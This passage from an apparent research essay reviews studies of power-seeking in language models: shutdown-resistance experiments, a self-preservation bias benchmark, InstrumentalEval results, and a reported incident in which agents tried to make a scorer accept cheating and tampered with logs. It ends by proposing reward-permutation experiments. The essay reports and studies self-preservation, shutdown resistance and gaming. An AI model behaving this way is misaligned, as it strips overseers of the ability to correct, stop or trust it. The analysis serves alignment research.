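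Between the first and last rows, 13 tasks stopped showing the behaviour and three started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about 2 per cent of the time. The paper reports different p-values for the decline in its abstract and main text, but all are below 0.05. A larger model from the same family showed a similar decline, from 27 tasks to 17, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last versions.

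The peak is less certain, because the two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of the responses at step 200. The decline could also be a result of the 1,024-token limit that Alparslan and colleagues set for each response. A reasoning model can use up that many tokens before it gives its answer, so if later versions reasoned for longer, more of their responses may have ended before they described a plan.

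OLMo's results begin after the model had been trained on example replies, so they don't compare the tuned model with the original predictor. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) compares the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3 on InstrumentalEval, using prompts that encourage or discourage instrumental behaviour. In the models with 30 billion parameters, the rate of instrumental behaviour differed between the two kinds of prompt by 35 percentage points for the base version and 69 points for the reasoning version. When prompts discouraged the behaviour, it appeared in 2.8 per cent of the instruction-tuned version's responses and 4.2 per cent of the reasoning version's.

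These differences mainly show that tuning makes a model follow instructions more closely, whether the instructions encourage or discourage the behavior. They don't show how often each version would behave this way without such instructions. A base model may also treat a task as a document to continue instead of a request to answer, so the same prompt may not test the same thing in both versions. These studies therefore don't cleanly compare a predictor with the agent that training might have made from it.

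Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent decisions rather than particular statements. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing its current AI system with one that scores up to 5 percentage points higher on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended the system it was playing both times. It exceeded 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models and ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning.

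To check whether the models were only playing their assigned roles, Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the scenarios as neutral outsiders. Models usually made much the same decisions in the role of the replacement as they did when neutral. In the models with the highest rates, the inconsistency came mostly from the role of the current system. This is some evidence of a particular reluctance to recommend one's own replacement. But a low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a low rate, also agreed to let systems with worse scores replace it.

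The Qwen3 results show why it is hard to attribute such behaviour to training. The 30-billion-parameter model had a rate of 76.6 per cent after instruction tuning but 33.2 per cent after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Migliarini and colleagues also tested a smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning turned on and off. The weights were the same, but the rate was 41.6 per cent with reasoning and 85.6 per cent without it. The gap between the two larger models could therefore come mostly from reasoning before answering rather than from different goals. Some reasoning models also identified the scenario as a test. Telling the larger reasoning model that the scenario was an evaluation lowered its rate to 19.7 per cent.

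In a study that first appeared in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 found a way to continue in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs.

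These models took actions that kept them running, which is closer to what the theorems are about than a written recommendation. But the researchers had asked them to solve the problems, so they may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to the task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested this explanation on three models. According to Thorstad, the resistance disappeared when the instructions explained that the models could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Much of the original result seems to come from conflicting instructions. A system that resists shutdown because it misunderstood its instructions could still be dangerous, but its behavior would not be evidence that most goals lead to resistance.

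A recent incident shows that trained agents with tools can also pursue an unintended aim for days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examines how OpenAI's agents jointly hacked the company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents spent several days trying to make an evaluation's scorer accept cheating and also tried to tamper with logs. A single misleading continuation of a prompt could explain an answer on InstrumentalEval much more easily than it could explain this behavior. The incident suggests that at least some trained systems choose actions for their later effects. It doesn't show how the agents would have behaved if their developers had trained them on a different reward function.

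### Retraining on permuted rewards

The theorems concern how many permutations of a reward function lead to power-seeking. The experiments don't measure this, because they vary the prompt, the model or the amount of training but don't permute the reward. A model that resists shutdown in 95 per cent of runs is still the product of one reward function, and most permutations of that function could lead to compliance.

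Researchers could test the theorem about retargetable choice rules directly by building a small environment with an off state and nine rooms where an agent can stay. They would assign ten different rewards to these ten states, shuffle them 200 times, and train a new agent on each version. The off state would give its reward at every step, as the rooms do, so that shutting down wasn't worse by design. If every agent settled in the state with the highest reward, about 90 per cent of them would avoid shutdown, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

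The researchers would then repeat the experiment with three rooms and with one. If the number of rooms explains the behaviour, the share of agents that avoid shutdown should fall to about 75 per cent with three rooms and 50 per cent with one. If it stays at 90 per cent, the agents probably tend to stay on regardless of their rewards. The researchers should also check how often each agent reaches its highest-reward state, because an unskilled agent may stay on just because it never finds the off switch.

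Krakovna and Kramar's result needs a different test because the important rewards in their setting belong to states the agent never visits during training, so shuffling those rewards wouldn't change the training. Researchers could train several hundred agents on the same reward function with different random starting weights, then place them all in an unfamiliar building. If training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal, at least half of the agents should avoid shutdown when there is one suitable room, and at least 90 per cent when there are nine. If agents generalize from familiar features, as Thorstad expects, changing the appearance of the off switch should affect how many avoid shutdown more than adding rooms does.

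For a language model, the researchers could describe the environment in text and reward the model for the room it finally reaches. They would call the off state "shutdown" in half of the runs and give it a neutral name, such as "room 7", in the other half. A difference in behaviour between the two halves would show how much the model's behaviour depends on what it has read about shutdown. In other runs, they would reward particular words in the model's last message and ignore the room. Shuffling those rewards should change what the model writes, but shouldn't systematically change where it ends up unless the two are connected in some other way.
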